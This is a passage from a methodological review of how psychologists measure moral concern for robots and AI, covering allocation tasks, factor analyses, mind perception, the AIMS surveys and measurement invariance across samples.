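In an allocation task, the same 131 people also divided 100 "moral units" among the sixteen categories, once as they thought people ideally should and once as they did in their own daily lives. Waytz and colleagues told them to treat the categories as non-overlapping, so that units for extended family did not also go to immediate family. The two divisions were similar.

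That instruction changes what step 16 means. On the clicking task, "all things in existence" includes everything in the earlier categories, even the participant's own family. On the allocation task, it includes only what the other fifteen categories leave out, which is mostly things that people have made. Step 16 is therefore the closest the scale comes to a separate category for machines, but it also covers other objects, such as spoons and car parks. A participant who gave it five units might have been thinking of robots, buildings or nothing in particular.

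Waytz and colleagues also combined each person's units into a single score by multiplying the units in each category by its step number and adding up the results:

W = 1·u₁ + 2·u₂ + … + 16·u₁₆

Someone who gives all 100 units to friends at step 4 scores 400. So does someone who gives 80 units to immediate family and 20 to everything left over at step 16, since 80 + 320 = 400. The two therefore count as equally expansive, although only the second reserves a large amount of concern for artefacts.

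A fixed total has a more serious consequence for the question of whether moral concern is one general trait. Since every person's units add up to 100, the variance of the total is zero. If the *k* categories vary equally, their average correlation with one another has to be

r = −1 / (k − 1)

When people divide a fixed number of units among sixteen categories, the correlation between categories averages about −.07 if all the categories vary equally. A person who cares more about everything can't show it, because there are no extra units to give. A factor analysis of such data would therefore not find a general factor, whatever people's real attitudes were. If a researcher added a category for robots, its correlations with the others would also tend to be negative, and a newspaper might report that people who care about robots care less about humans. Even people who split their units evenly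 would appear to care less about humans after the change, because they would give them 56% of the units when nine of the sixteen categories are human, but 53% once robots become the seventeenth.

Waytz and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They called the limit an artificial constraint and removed it in a further study, where 263 people could give any amount to any category. Conservatism had correlated at .32 with giving to humans only when the budget was fixed, but it correlated at .14 with the share given to humans when there was no limit. The change in format may not explain this drop of more than half, because the two studies used different samples, with average ages of 36 and 28, and the difference between the correlations falls just short of significance.

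Waytz and colleagues also report that conservatism was unrelated to the total number of units people gave (r = .04), and conclude that liberals and conservatives distribute their concern differently but don't differ in how much they have. The evidence that they have the same amount is thin. With an unlimited budget, participants could express any level of concern but had no common unit to express it in, and their totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. A correlation with raw totals like these depends almost entirely on the few people who typed the longest numbers. Waytz and colleagues found the same pattern after leaving out the most extreme person, but the next most extreme would then have dominated the correlation.

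There is some case for a fixed budget. Waytz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people share out empathy as if they had a limited supply, and nobody can spend the same hour caring for a parent and repairing a robot. But Waytz and colleagues introduced the units as a capacity to help, to give and to be charitable, and much of what people might owe a machine involves none of these. Not kicking a robot, for example, takes no time or money. A participant who thinks tormenting a robot would be seriously wrong, but sees no reason to donate to one, would reasonably give it zero units.

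### Ranks and sliders

A ranking preserves even less information about moral concern than a fixed budget does. The table shows how much concern three imaginary people would express for each entity on a scale from 0 to 100, how they would divide 100 units in proportion to that concern, and how they would rank the entities.

| Person | Concern for family, dog, robot | Units, rounded | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
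| A | 100, 80, 40 | 45, 36, 18 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 50, 40, 20 | 45, 36, 18 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 100, 20, 10 | 77, 15, 8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Respondent A cares twice as much about the robot as B and four times as much as C. The budget distinguishes C from the other two but not A from B, because it records only the proportions in which each person divides their concern. All three give the same ranking. The conjoint experiment on invented beings had the same limit as the ranking, since choosing between two beings amounts to ranking a list of two.

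The average order of concern is among the more reproducible findings in this field, which favours ranking. The four studies in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* found the same descending order, from family and close friends down to murderers. Ranking also stops respondents from rating everything highly. But an average order can hide a minority who would rank a chatbot above their neighbours.

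A robot's rank depends on what else is on the list. The slider ratings cannot be combined with the four-circle ratings from 2016, where plants and villains came last, to show that Americans put robots about level with apple trees or murderers, because the studies used different questions and scales. Respondents would have to judge all of these entities in one task. A general scale that includes robots can supply that comparison if the researchers publish the average for each entity and not just the total.

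Ranking above a murderer would be little evidence of moral concern in any case. People put villains last because they condemn them, so an entity can outrank villains without receiving any concern at all. In the picture study, children of every age cared more about objects, including a plate, than about villains.

Sliders record how much concern a respondent has, which rankings don't, and they let a respondent care about a robot without rating anything else lower. Their weakness is at the bottom of the scale. The rock in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* scored nearly 12 out of 100, probably in large part because some respondents answered carelessly or were reluctant to drag the slider all the way to zero. At face value, the Roomba vacuum cleaner received 19% of the patiency of an adult human and Jennie the robot puppy received 38%. If the rock's rating is treated as the true zero, the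 shares fall to 8% and 29%.

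## Whether the scales measure one thing or several

If moral concern is one general trait, people who feel obligations to foreigners, dolphins and forests will usually also think that robots deserve fair treatment. To test this, researchers have to give the same people both a general scale of moral concern and questions about machines, which they have rarely done. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* is the fullest attempt. It examined whether moral concern is one general trait, several related attitudes, or a mixture of the two.

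### Nine measures in the same people

Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and kept the 283 who passed an attention check. They told participants that "robots/AI" meant intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, that may exist now or in the future, including virtual copies of human brains. Participants then completed nine measures.

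| Measure | What participants answered | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, AIs of 2021 | Six sliders, three on thinking and three on feeling | .82 |
| Mind perception, future AIs | The same six sliders | .86 |
| Value of feelings, AIs of 2021 | Whether their feelings are worth the same as human feelings | one item |
| Value of feelings, future AIs | The same question | one item |
| Moral expansiveness | Twelve entities, including "robots" and "AI", placed in Crimston and colleagues' four circles | .80 |
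| Moral exclusion | Three statements, such as that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings | .91 |
| Activism | Three statements, such as willingness to join an online campaign against discrimination towards AI | .93 |
| Policy support | Six policies, such as a ban on cruel treatment of fully autonomous AI | .89 |
| Donation | How much of a $2 bonus to give to groups that work for nonhumans or against future suffering | one item |

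A high score on the exclusion scale means less concern. Its sign is reversed below, so a higher score means a person includes AIs in the scope of justice, the set of beings to whom rules of fairness apply.

The table below compares two of the measures, the general expansiveness score and inclusion in the scope of justice, with the measures that cover only AI.

| AI measure | Correlation with expansiveness | Correlation with inclusion |
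|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, AIs of 2021 | .08 | .41 |
| Mind perception, future AIs | .16 | .58 |
| Value of feelings, AIs of 2021 | .24 | .59 |
| Value of feelings, future AIs | .25 | .77 |
| Inclusion in the scope of justice | .26 | |
| Activism | .24 | .80 |
| Policy support | .30 | .81 |

The inclusion, activism and policy support scales correlate so strongly that they may all measure one attitude. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between inclusion and policy support from .81 to about .90, but the correlation between expansiveness and policy support only from .30 to about .36.

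The expansiveness score is an even weaker predictor than these figures suggest, because "robots" and "AI" are two of its twelve entries, so it already contains some of what it is supposed to predict. An alpha of .80 over twelve items implies an average correlation between items of .25, so a single answer about an ordinary new entity should correlate with the total at about .45. Whole scales on AI reached .30 at most, even though they have far less random error than a single answer. Concern for machines is related to concern for people, animals and plants, but much more weakly than those kinds of concern are related to one another on average.

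Some of the contrast may come from the way people answer. The scales on inclusion, activism and policy all use agree-disagree statements, and anyone who tends to agree with statements will score high on all three. There is a hint of this in the activism scale, which originally had six items, three of them about protecting people from AI, such as signing a petition against its harmful behaviour. People who were willing to campaign for AI tended to endorse those items too, and the researchers dropped them. They suspected that respondents were confused, but a habit of agreeing, or a general willingness to sign petitions, would have the same effect. A habit of agreeing is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between .30 and .81, though.

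Pauketat and Anthis also sorted the participants into three clusters, using their moral consideration scores and the emotions they felt towards AI. One cluster had 63 people who scored high on nearly everything, and the middle and low clusters had 110 each. This is weak evidence for a single trait, even though the same people scored high on several measures, because the method will divide almost any set of positively correlated scores into high, middle and low groups. The number of clusters was also uncertain, since one statistical criterion favoured two and another favoured eight. Most of the scores concerned AI, so the groups differ mainly in their attitudes to AI.

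### Thirty-eight items, six factors, three dimensions

The paper's abstract describes a factor analysis of eight indices that found three dimensions, but both numbers are a little misleading. The researchers left out the donation measure and analysed the 38 individual items behind the other eight. They fitted models with one to six factors, and the six-factor model fitted best.

| Factor | Items that load on it | Size of loadings |
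|---|---|---|
| Practical consideration | Inclusion, activism and policy support; value of future AIs' feelings | .52 to 1.00 |
| Comfortable expansion | Neighbour, person of a different religion, charity worker, refugee, murderer, chimpanzee, chicken | .43 to .78 |
| Current emotion | Feeling in AIs of 2021; value of their feelings | .45 to .93 |
| Future emotion | Feeling in future AIs | .86 to .93 |
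| Cognition perception | Thinking in AIs of 2021 and in future AIs | .49 to .82 |
| Novel expansion | Apple tree, robot, AI | .35 to .46 |

A one-factor model fitted the data badly. Its RMSEA, on which lower is better, was .139, compared with .069 for a six-factor model. The Tucker-Lewis index compares a model with one in which the items are unrelated, and researchers usually want a value of .90 or above. The one-factor model scored .50 and the six-factor model scored .88. The answers to the 38 items therefore do not reflect a single quality, although even the six-factor model falls slightly short of the usual standard on this index.

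Pauketat and Anthis proposed the three dimensions after finding the six factors, which they wrote "correspond roughly" to mind perception (the two emotion factors and the cognition factor), psychological expansion (the two expansion factors) and practical consideration. The fit statistics did not support a three-factor model (RMSEA = .111, Tucker-Lewis index = .68), though the grouping is a reasonable way to organise the results. The researchers did not test the six factors on new people, and their 283 participants amounted to between seven and eight per item, fewer than the ten in the reviewers' rule of thumb.

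Similar wording probably helped produce several of the factors. The future-emotion factor consists of three sliders on having emotions, having feelings and being emotional, and hardly anyone would give them different answers. The practical factor is more convincing because its items cover different subjects, namely fairness, campaigning, specific policies and the worth of AIs' feelings. But nearly all of them are agree-disagree statements, and the researchers adapted the fairness and campaigning items from the same earlier study, so a shared format may be part of the reason the factor's items correlate.

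On the expansiveness scale, participants placed "robot" and "AI" using the same four circles as for the refugee and the chicken. If the factor that held the people and animals only reflected this shared format, "robot" and "AI" should have loaded on it too, but they loaded only .13 and .16. They loaded .35 and .37 on the factor with the apple tree, and .37 and .39 on practical consideration, whose other items were all questions about AI in a different format. When people place a robot in a moral circle, their answer seems to depend more on their attitude to AI than on how generously they place everyone else.

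According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants in a 2022 study put robots and AI at the fringes of the moral circle, further out than apple trees and murderers. Because they placed all of these entities in the same task, this comparison is sounder than one that combines results from different studies.

### What predicts each score

If two scores measure the same quality, the same things should predict them. Pauketat and Anthis tested about fifteen possible predictors, adding them in groups after demographic characteristics. The table gives the standardised coefficient for each predictor at the step when it entered the model. This is the number of standard deviations a score changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

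| Predictor | Inclusion in the scope of justice | Mind perception, future AIs | Moral expansiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism (prejudice against AI for not being biological) | −.48 | −.30 | −.18 |
| Techno-animism (belief that technology can have a spirit) | .38 | .28 | .02 |
| Identity as a science fiction fan | .36 | .30 | .07 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | .29 | .19 | .08 |
| Global citizenship | .16 | .16 | .23 |
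| Tendency to think abstractly | .00 | −.01 | .19 |
| Variance that all predictors explain | 70% | 44% | 17% |

The four strongest predictors of the AI measures were substratism, science fiction fandom, techno-animism and positive emotions. Three of them describe how a person feels about technology, or stories about it, more than how widely the person's sympathies extend. The four predicted expansiveness weakly or not at all, and substratism's link with it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The best predictors of expansiveness were a sense of global citizenship and a tendency to think abstractly, neither of which concerns machines.

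The 70% for inclusion makes the theory look somewhat better than it is. One of the substratism items states that artificial beings always count for less than humans morally, and agreeing with it partly answers the question of whether fairness applies to such beings. The coefficient of −.48 is therefore partly due to the two scales measuring the same opinion. Science fiction fandom and techno-animism don't overlap with the outcome in this way, and they separate the AI scores from the expansiveness score just as clearly.

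### Why the factor counts do not line up

The Moral Concern for Robots Scale has three factors, the Perceived Moral Patiency Scale has six, Zhao and colleagues found four in a list of only people, and Pauketat and Anthis reported six or three. These counts come from analyses of different things, so they don't show that concern for robots has twice as many parts on one scale as on another.

Researchers can factor individual items or whole indices, and the choice can change how many factors they find, even in the same data. Averaging items into an index hides any differences between them from the analysis. The published correlations from the 2022 study allow a rough illustration. A single component extracted from the eight index scores, leaving out the donation, would account for about 58% of their variance. Expansiveness would load on it at only about .35, and the other seven scores at about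 .6 to .9. An analyst might well conclude that attitudes to AI are essentially one thing and that general expansiveness is largely separate. The researchers factored the items behind the same scores and found six factors, which separated seeing thought in AI from seeing feeling in it. The mind perception index averages the two, so no analysis of indices could have found that split.

Analysing individual items can instead produce too many factors, because three paraphrases of one question can form a factor of their own. A topic with more items is more likely to appear as a factor or to split into several, so the number of factors depends partly on how many questions the researchers wrote about each topic.

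The factors also depend on which AIs the questions ask about. When people rated the worth of AIs' feelings, once for AIs in 2021 and once for future AIs, the two ratings correlated at only .59 and landed on different factors. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) explains that the AIMS survey has separate sets of questions for sentient AIs, all AIs and particular types. An analyst who mixed these sets could find factors that correspond to targets, while one who asked about a single target would find factors that correspond to kinds of treatment.

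Some analyses compare the entities being rated, and others compare the people rating them. Average ratings for a rock, a chicken, a toddler and an adult will make thinking and feeling look closely related, because the entities with more of one tend to have more of the other. Ratings of a single chatbot may not show this pattern, since many people credit it with thought but not feeling. This is probably one reason researchers disagree on how many dimensions perceived minds have. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites work that found one, two or three, and *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* adds a model with five.

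### Mind perception as a part of concern or a cause of it

Three of the six factors in the 2022 study are about what AIs can think or feel. They should be counted as dimensions of moral consideration only if seeing a mind in a machine is a form of moral consideration, rather than something that leads to it.

Pauketat and Anthis treated mind perception as a form of moral consideration, alongside activism and support for policies. They reasoned that a being needs emotional capacities to be a moral patient, so someone who attributes feelings to an AI already accepts that it meets this requirement. A defender of this view could add that any being able to suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that it's hard to sincerely believe a being can suffer and still give that interest no weight.

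But even if seeing a mind in something were required for moral concern, it wouldn't be part of that concern. Many people believe that chickens feel pain and still give them little concern. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* also reports the reverse. Americans rated a river about as low as inanimate objects on thinking and feeling but high on moral patiency, and they gave a corporation moderate patiency despite seeing little feeling in it. If people can do either without the other, seeing a mind and giving concern are different judgments. Confirmatory factor analysis in the same study supports this, favouring four separate constructs (thinking, feeling, moral agency and moral patiency) over models with one or two. However, each construct had only two items, and the two on feeling differ in little more than the words "pain" and "pleasure", which makes separate factors easy to find.

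Most psychologists in the field think people grant an entity moral standing because they perceive it to have the right sort of mind. LaTourelle (2022), in a dissertation that tests this idea, calls it the received view. The best-known version holds that perceived feeling matters most. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* describes the earlier evidence for this as mixed and mostly Western, and reports a study of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, an entity's moral standing was most strongly related to its perceived sentience. This is good evidence that the link is widespread, but a correlation doesn't show whether perceiving sentience leads people to grant moral standing or the reverse.

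Seeing a moral wrong can also lead people to attribute mind. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, participants attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state when they saw someone intentionally harm the victim. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013) quotes the psychologist Adrian Ward, who conducted the research, as saying that people seem to believe an entity needs a mind to take part in a moral interaction. On that account, people see a wrong first and then attribute a mind to the victim. Participants attributed less mind to conscious victims when they saw them harmed, so harm may increase the mind attributed to machines only while people assume that machines lack minds.

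Experiments that change how much mind people see in an AI are the better test of the causal view, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four. Participants read about Corion, a fictional smart assistant. The second experiment had 256 participants. Some read that Corion had moods and had felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room, and others read that it felt nothing.

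| Outcome | Effect of describing Corion as sentient, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mind perceived in Corion | 2.14 |
| Inclusion of AIs in the scope of justice | 0.26 |
| Agreement that AIs deserve good treatment | 0.24 (not significant) |

Perceived mind rose by about 45 points on a 100-point scale, while inclusion in the scope of justice rose by 0.4 on a 7-point scale. If the two scales measured one quality, they should have changed by comparable amounts. The comparison is weakened, though, because the questions about mind concerned Corion and the moral questions concerned AIs in general. In the experiment with the saboteur Ezal, opinion of AIs in general moved about half as far as opinion of Ezal itself. If the same ratio held here, concern for Corion would have risen by about half a standard deviation, still only a quarter of the effect on perceived mind.

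The results of the fourth experiment, with 1,451 participants, are harder to explain by wording. It varied both sentience and autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Sentience accounted for much more of the variation in perceived mind than autonomy did (partial eta squared, a measure of the share of variance explained, was .49 against .11). But the two had nearly equal effects on agreement that AIs deserve good treatment, at .02 each. Participants saw the most mind in a Corion with both capacities, but that version did not produce the most moral consideration, so concern doesn't rise in step with the amount of mind people see. Either capacity raised consideration above the level for a Corion with neither, and adding the other made no clear further difference.

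Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argue in *Cruel nature* that earlier work on moral standing had looked only at patiency and agency, and that people also weigh whether an entity's disposition is harmful or benevolent. This agrees with the evidence that good conduct towards humans raises concern for an AI and sabotage lowers it.

Together, this evidence favours treating mind perception as one of several causes of moral concern, and possibly also an effect of it, but not a part of it. Pauketat, first author on both the 2022 study and the Corion experiments, now analyses mind perception and moral concern as separate outcomes. If that is right, only two of the three dimensions in the 2022 study are dimensions of moral consideration, and the measures that cover AI mostly reflect one of them.

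### What a high alpha hides

Researchers who present a new scale usually report alpha as evidence that its items belong together. The full Moral Expansiveness Scale reaches .92 although its thirty items correlate at only about .28 on average. The three exclusion items of 2022 have almost the same alpha, .91. Solving the alpha formula for the average correlation gives

r = α / (k − (k − 1) α)

For the exclusion items, the average inter-item correlation is .91 / (3 − 1.82), or about .77. The thirty-item scale's alpha is high because it has many items, while the three-item scale's is high because its items agree closely. Similar alphas can therefore describe very different scales. The closer agreement doesn't prove that the short scale is better, because three near-paraphrases would also agree closely.

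A bifactor model answers the question that alpha leaves open, which is how much of a total score comes from something that all the items share. In this model, every item reflects a general factor and one group factor:

x_i = g_i G + s_i S + e_i

Here G is the general factor, S is the factor for the item's own group, g_i and s_i are the loadings, and e_i is everything specific to the item. The factors are uncorrelated with one another. For example, a scale might have a general factor for concern about machines, plus one factor for items on protecting robots from harm and another for items on their freedom.

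Suppose a scale has three items on each of two topics, and every item loads .5 on the general factor and .6 on its group factor. The general factor then accounts for .25 of each item's variance and the group factor for .36. The remaining .39 is unique to the item. When a researcher adds the six answers, the loadings on a shared factor add up before they are squared, so factors that more items share contribute more to the variance of the total.

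| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | (6 × .5)² | 9.00 | 51% |
| Two group factors | 2 × (3 × .6)² | 6.48 | 36% |
| Items' own variance | 6 × .39 | 2.34 | 13% |
| Total score | | 17.82 | 100% |

The general and group factors together account for 87% of the variance in total scores. This proportion, .87, is omega total, a measure of reliability that counts everything the items share with at least one other item. The general factor alone accounts for .51, which is called omega hierarchical. So about half of the differences between people's totals reflect general concern, and most of the rest reflect how they feel about protection or freedom in particular. Alpha for these items would be about .80, well above the usual minimum, but a scale with only one factor could have the same alpha, so a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures only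 one thing.

Scoring the two topics separately doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a score on three items from one group, the group's own factor accounts for about 49% of the variance and the general factor for about 34%. A "protection" score therefore mixes the two factors, and its correlation with age, for example, could come from either one.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the Moral Expansiveness Scale. In the first American sample, the average correlation was .64 within its two clusters, people and nature, and .30 between them. If we leave out family and villains and assume that all correlations of each kind are equal, the general factor accounts for about 58% of the variance in the total over the remaining eight categories, and the two clusters account for about a third. This supports the general-trait view for people, animals and nature better than a sceptic might expect,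 but the total is still a good deal less general than an alpha of .92 suggests.

When a bifactor model has only two groups of items, the data can't determine how strongly each group reflects the general factor unless the analyst assumes something, such as equal loadings, as both calculations above do. Three or more groups avoid this problem. Bifactor models are also so flexible that they often fit better than rival models even when the general factor has no clear meaning. For example, respondents' habit of agreeing with statements would produce a general factor as readily as moral concern would.

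### The joint analyses so far and what would settle the matter

The 2022 study still comes closest to a joint analysis of general concern, concern for AI and mind perception, but it had no items on switching machines off or owning them, and it asked about AIs only as a group. The confirmatory analysis in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* covers mind and moral standing for real products but includes no scale of general concern. The Corion experiments measured mind perception and two kinds of moral consideration in the same people, but treated them as outcomes to compare. *Digital Companionship* (2025) gave ChatGPT and Replika users established scales of the mind and moral qualities people attribute to AI, but scored each scale separately by averaging its items. No published study up to 2026 appears to have factor-analysed a general scale, a scale written for robots and a measure of mind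 perception together in one sample.

Such a study would need the same people to answer all three, with at least three groups of items on different kinds of treatment, such as harm, freedom and deletion. To distinguish a general attitude from a habit of agreeing, it would have to ask some questions in more than one format and word some so that agreement means less concern. Each participant should answer the robot items about at least two named systems, such as a chatbot and a robot puppy, so that the model can separate differences between treatments from differences between targets. The analysis would also need a second sample of several hundred people, like the one Yamada, Kanda and Arimitsu used for their robot scale, and the researchers would have to state the competing models in advance.

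The result would depend mainly on how the machine items load. If they load on the general factor about as strongly as the items on foreigners and cows do, a person's total score partly reflects concern for machines, and researchers can add a robot to a general list without much loss. If they load near zero on that factor and strongly on one of their own, as the 2022 figures of .13 for robots and .16 for AI suggest they might, the general scales measure something other than concern for machines. The items could also split by system, with the chatbot items on one factor and the puppy items on another. Even a scale written for machines would then need a separate score for each kind.

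Factor analysis can't show whether mind perception is a cause of moral concern or a part of it, even with a large sample, because in either case it would correlate with the other parts of concern. To test whether it is a cause, researchers could repeat the Corion experiments but ask the moral questions about Corion as well as about AIs in general.

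## Whether scores can be compared across samples, countries and years

Many people who cite these scores want to compare averages, for example to learn whether Americans care more about AI than they did before ChatGPT, or whether voters in one country care more than voters in another. Factor analysis within one sample can't settle either question, because two groups can share the same factors and still score differently for reasons unrelated to concern.

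### The AIMS indices

The AIMS survey has tracked American opinion for longer than any other study of its kind. For its first wave, in November and December 2021, the market research company Ipsos recruited 1,232 adults through its own and other online panels. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They estimated that weighting reduced the precision of the results to about that of an unweighted sample of 942.

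Most of the questions feed into indices, which are simple averages of several answers. Six of them appear in later comparisons.

| Index | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 4 | How far current robots/AIs are capable of "experiencing emotions" |
| AI moral concern | 11 | How much moral concern the respondent should show for AI personal assistants |
| Treatment of sentient AI | 6 | "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong" |
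| Caution | 3 | "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" |
| Activism | 9 | "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" |
| Perceived threat | 3 | "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally" |

The indices cover different kinds of machines. The mind perception index is about machines that exist in the year of the survey. The treatment and activism indices are almost entirely about sentient machines, which may not exist. The moral concern index averages ratings of eleven types, from factory robots to digital copies of human brains.

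The caution index is the easiest to misread because support for a ban is poor evidence of concern for AI. Two of its three items are about banning AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, and a respondent could support the ban on sentience out of fear of sentient machines or concern for their welfare. In 2021, caution was unrelated to the moral consideration of sentient AIs. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, pooled the 2021 and 2023 waves and found that caution correlated at .47 with perceived threat.

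The same paper reports alphas of .82 for mind perception, .87 for the three bans and .90 for perceived threat. These alphas imply that the three ban items correlate strongly with each other, at about .69 on average, as do the three threat items, at about .75. The average for the four mind perception items is about .53, which is unsurprising because two of them are about feeling and two about thinking.

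Respondents could also answer "no opinion", and on average 17% did so for the items on the treatment of sentient AI, compared with 4% for the items on animals. Pauketat and colleagues leave these people out when they report percentages, but when they compute an index, they give them a score of 4, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7. The percentage can therefore change while the index stays the same. If 56 people out of 100 agree with a statement, 24 disagree and 20 have no opinion, agreement is 70%. If the 20 later make up their minds and split evenly, agreement falls to 66%, even though nobody who agreed has changed their mind. If everyone who agrees scores 6 and everyone who disagrees scores 2, the average is 4.64 both before and after.

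In the first wave, 74.91% of people with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48.25% agreed that they deserve to be "included in the moral circle". Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that they never explained that phrase to respondents, who may have misunderstood it.

### Three waves, from 2021 to 2024

The second wave, in April and May 2023, had 1,169 respondents and followed the release of ChatGPT by a few months. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that perceived mind and moral concern for AI both rose significantly after 2021. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, had given a more cautious account. They compared 93 items and indices across the two waves and found nine significant changes after correcting for the number of tests. Perceived threat rose. Perceived mind also rose, mainly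 because people now thought AIs were more able to think analytically.

The only significant rise in moral concern they single out was for animal-like companion robots. Concern for other types, such as language algorithms, also rose, but by amounts that chance could explain. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 74.9% to 71.1%, which was not a significant change either. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to attribute more thought to AI and see more danger in it, but there was little evidence that their moral concern for it grew.

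A supplementary survey of 1,099 people in 2023 is harder to compare with either wave. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), AIMS used several terms for its targets, including "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT) and "chatbots". A difference between two AIMS percentages may therefore come from a difference in the terms used.

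The newest available wave dates from November and December 2024, so it was almost two years old by October 2026. Its researchers published their analysis in February 2026. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Over the same years, the share of respondents who had had a conversation with a robot or AI rose from 16% to 20% and then 29%, while the share who believed that sentient AIs already exist hardly changed, at 16%, 18% and 17%.

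### Two American samples in the same weeks

Ipsos and its partners recruited 1,099 people for the 2024 wave. Pauketat and colleagues also gave the survey to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, using its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items.

| Index | Ipsos | Prolific | Gap | Gap that the measured characteristics predict |
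|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0–100) | 45.61 | 40.62 | 4.99 | −2.21 |
| AI moral concern | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Caution | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Activism | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.23 | −0.25 |
| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

Judging by the standard errors, the gap in AI moral concern is about 0.45 standard deviations, while the gaps on the other five indices are between about 0.14 and 0.22. AI moral concern, the index closest to this field's subject, therefore depends most on where researchers recruit respondents.

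In the Ipsos sample, 66% supported the ban, compared with 57% in the Prolific sample. This nine-point gap between samples from the same weeks is larger than the eight-point rise in the Ipsos samples over three years. If the researchers had moved the survey to Prolific in 2024, support would have appeared to fall from 62% to 57%.

The samples contained different people. The Prolific respondents were more liberal, and 36% of them were not religious, compared with 22% of the Ipsos sample. About 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29%, and 16% had none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 48%. Pauketat and colleagues tested adjusting for such differences with the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which economists developed to study wage gaps. It estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with the answers, multiplies that by the difference between the samples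 on the characteristic, and adds up the results. The total is the explained part of the gap in answers between the samples, and the rest is unexplained.

The last column of the table shows how poorly the measured characteristics explain the gap between the samples. For AI moral concern, they account for 0.02 of the 0.43 points, which leaves 95.7% unexplained. For four of the indices, they predict a gap in the wrong direction. People with more exposure to AI tend to express more concern for it, so the Prolific respondents, who had more exposure, should have expressed more concern than the Ipsos sample, but they expressed less. Adjusting for the characteristics that researchers usually record therefore can't make Prolific answers match Ipsos answers.

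The two panels may differ partly in how people answer. Ipsos respondents scored higher on all six indices, including some that would not be expected to rise together. In the pooled data from 2021 and 2023, people who perceived more threat from AI perceived slightly less mind in it (a correlation of −.15), yet the Ipsos sample of 2024 was higher on both. Ipsos respondents would produce that pattern if they were more inclined to agree with statements and push sliders to the right. In their report on the first wave, Pauketat and colleagues considered whether a habit of agreeing had raised their figures. They were somewhat reassured that respondents also agreed that AIs are threatening and should be subservient to humans, but someone who agrees with everything would agree with those statements too.

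A habit of agreeing would not explain why the gap is so much larger for AI moral concern than for the other indices, so real differences in opinion probably also contribute. It is also unclear from the data which sample's scores are closer to people's actual views. The Ipsos sample is the better guide to how a cross-section of Americans would answer, because it matched the census on education and income as well as on age and sex, but its members did not necessarily answer more carefully.

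### What this means for scales validated on online panels

Researchers validated most of the scales in this field on paid online participants, so the published averages may differ considerably from those of the general public. Results can differ even between samples from the same online marketplace. For example, the two 2016 samples for the Moral Expansiveness Scale were ten points apart.

Correlations and factors should hold up better. If everyone on one panel scored 0.4 points higher than they would have on another, every correlation would stay the same. But correlations can change if the gap comes from a minority who give high answers to everything. Suppose two unrelated questions have answers from 1 to 5, and 90% of people average 2.5 on each, with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 10% answer 5 to both. The two questions will then correlate at about .38 across the whole sample.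 A panel with more such respondents will therefore seem to offer better evidence that moral concern is one general trait.

An index can be highly reliable on every panel and still have a different average on each. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports an alpha of .93 for the three AIMS items on harm from AI, close to the .90 in the pooled AIMS waves, and .90 for the three items on bans.

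Differences between panels are less of a problem for experiments such as the ones about the fictional assistant Corion. Researchers randomly assign people from one panel to different conditions, so anything peculiar to the panel affects every condition alike. The size of an effect may still vary between panels, since a story about an AI with moods could impress someone who has never talked to a chatbot more than someone who uses one daily.

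### How equal concern can produce unequal scores

To say exactly what measurement invariance requires, the earlier factor model needs one addition, a baseline for each item:

x_ig = τ_ig + λ_ig F + e_i

Here x_ig is the answer to item *i* by a person in group *g*, F is the person's concern, λ_ig is the loading and τ_ig is the intercept, the average answer from people with zero concern. Suppose countries A and B both have an average concern of 4, and every loading is 0.5. In country B, the word translators chose for "respect" means little more than politeness, so people agree more readily that robots deserve it.

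| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to damage a robot | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
| Robots deserve respect | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 2.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 |
| A robot's welfare matters | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |
| **Average** | **3.33** | **3.83** |

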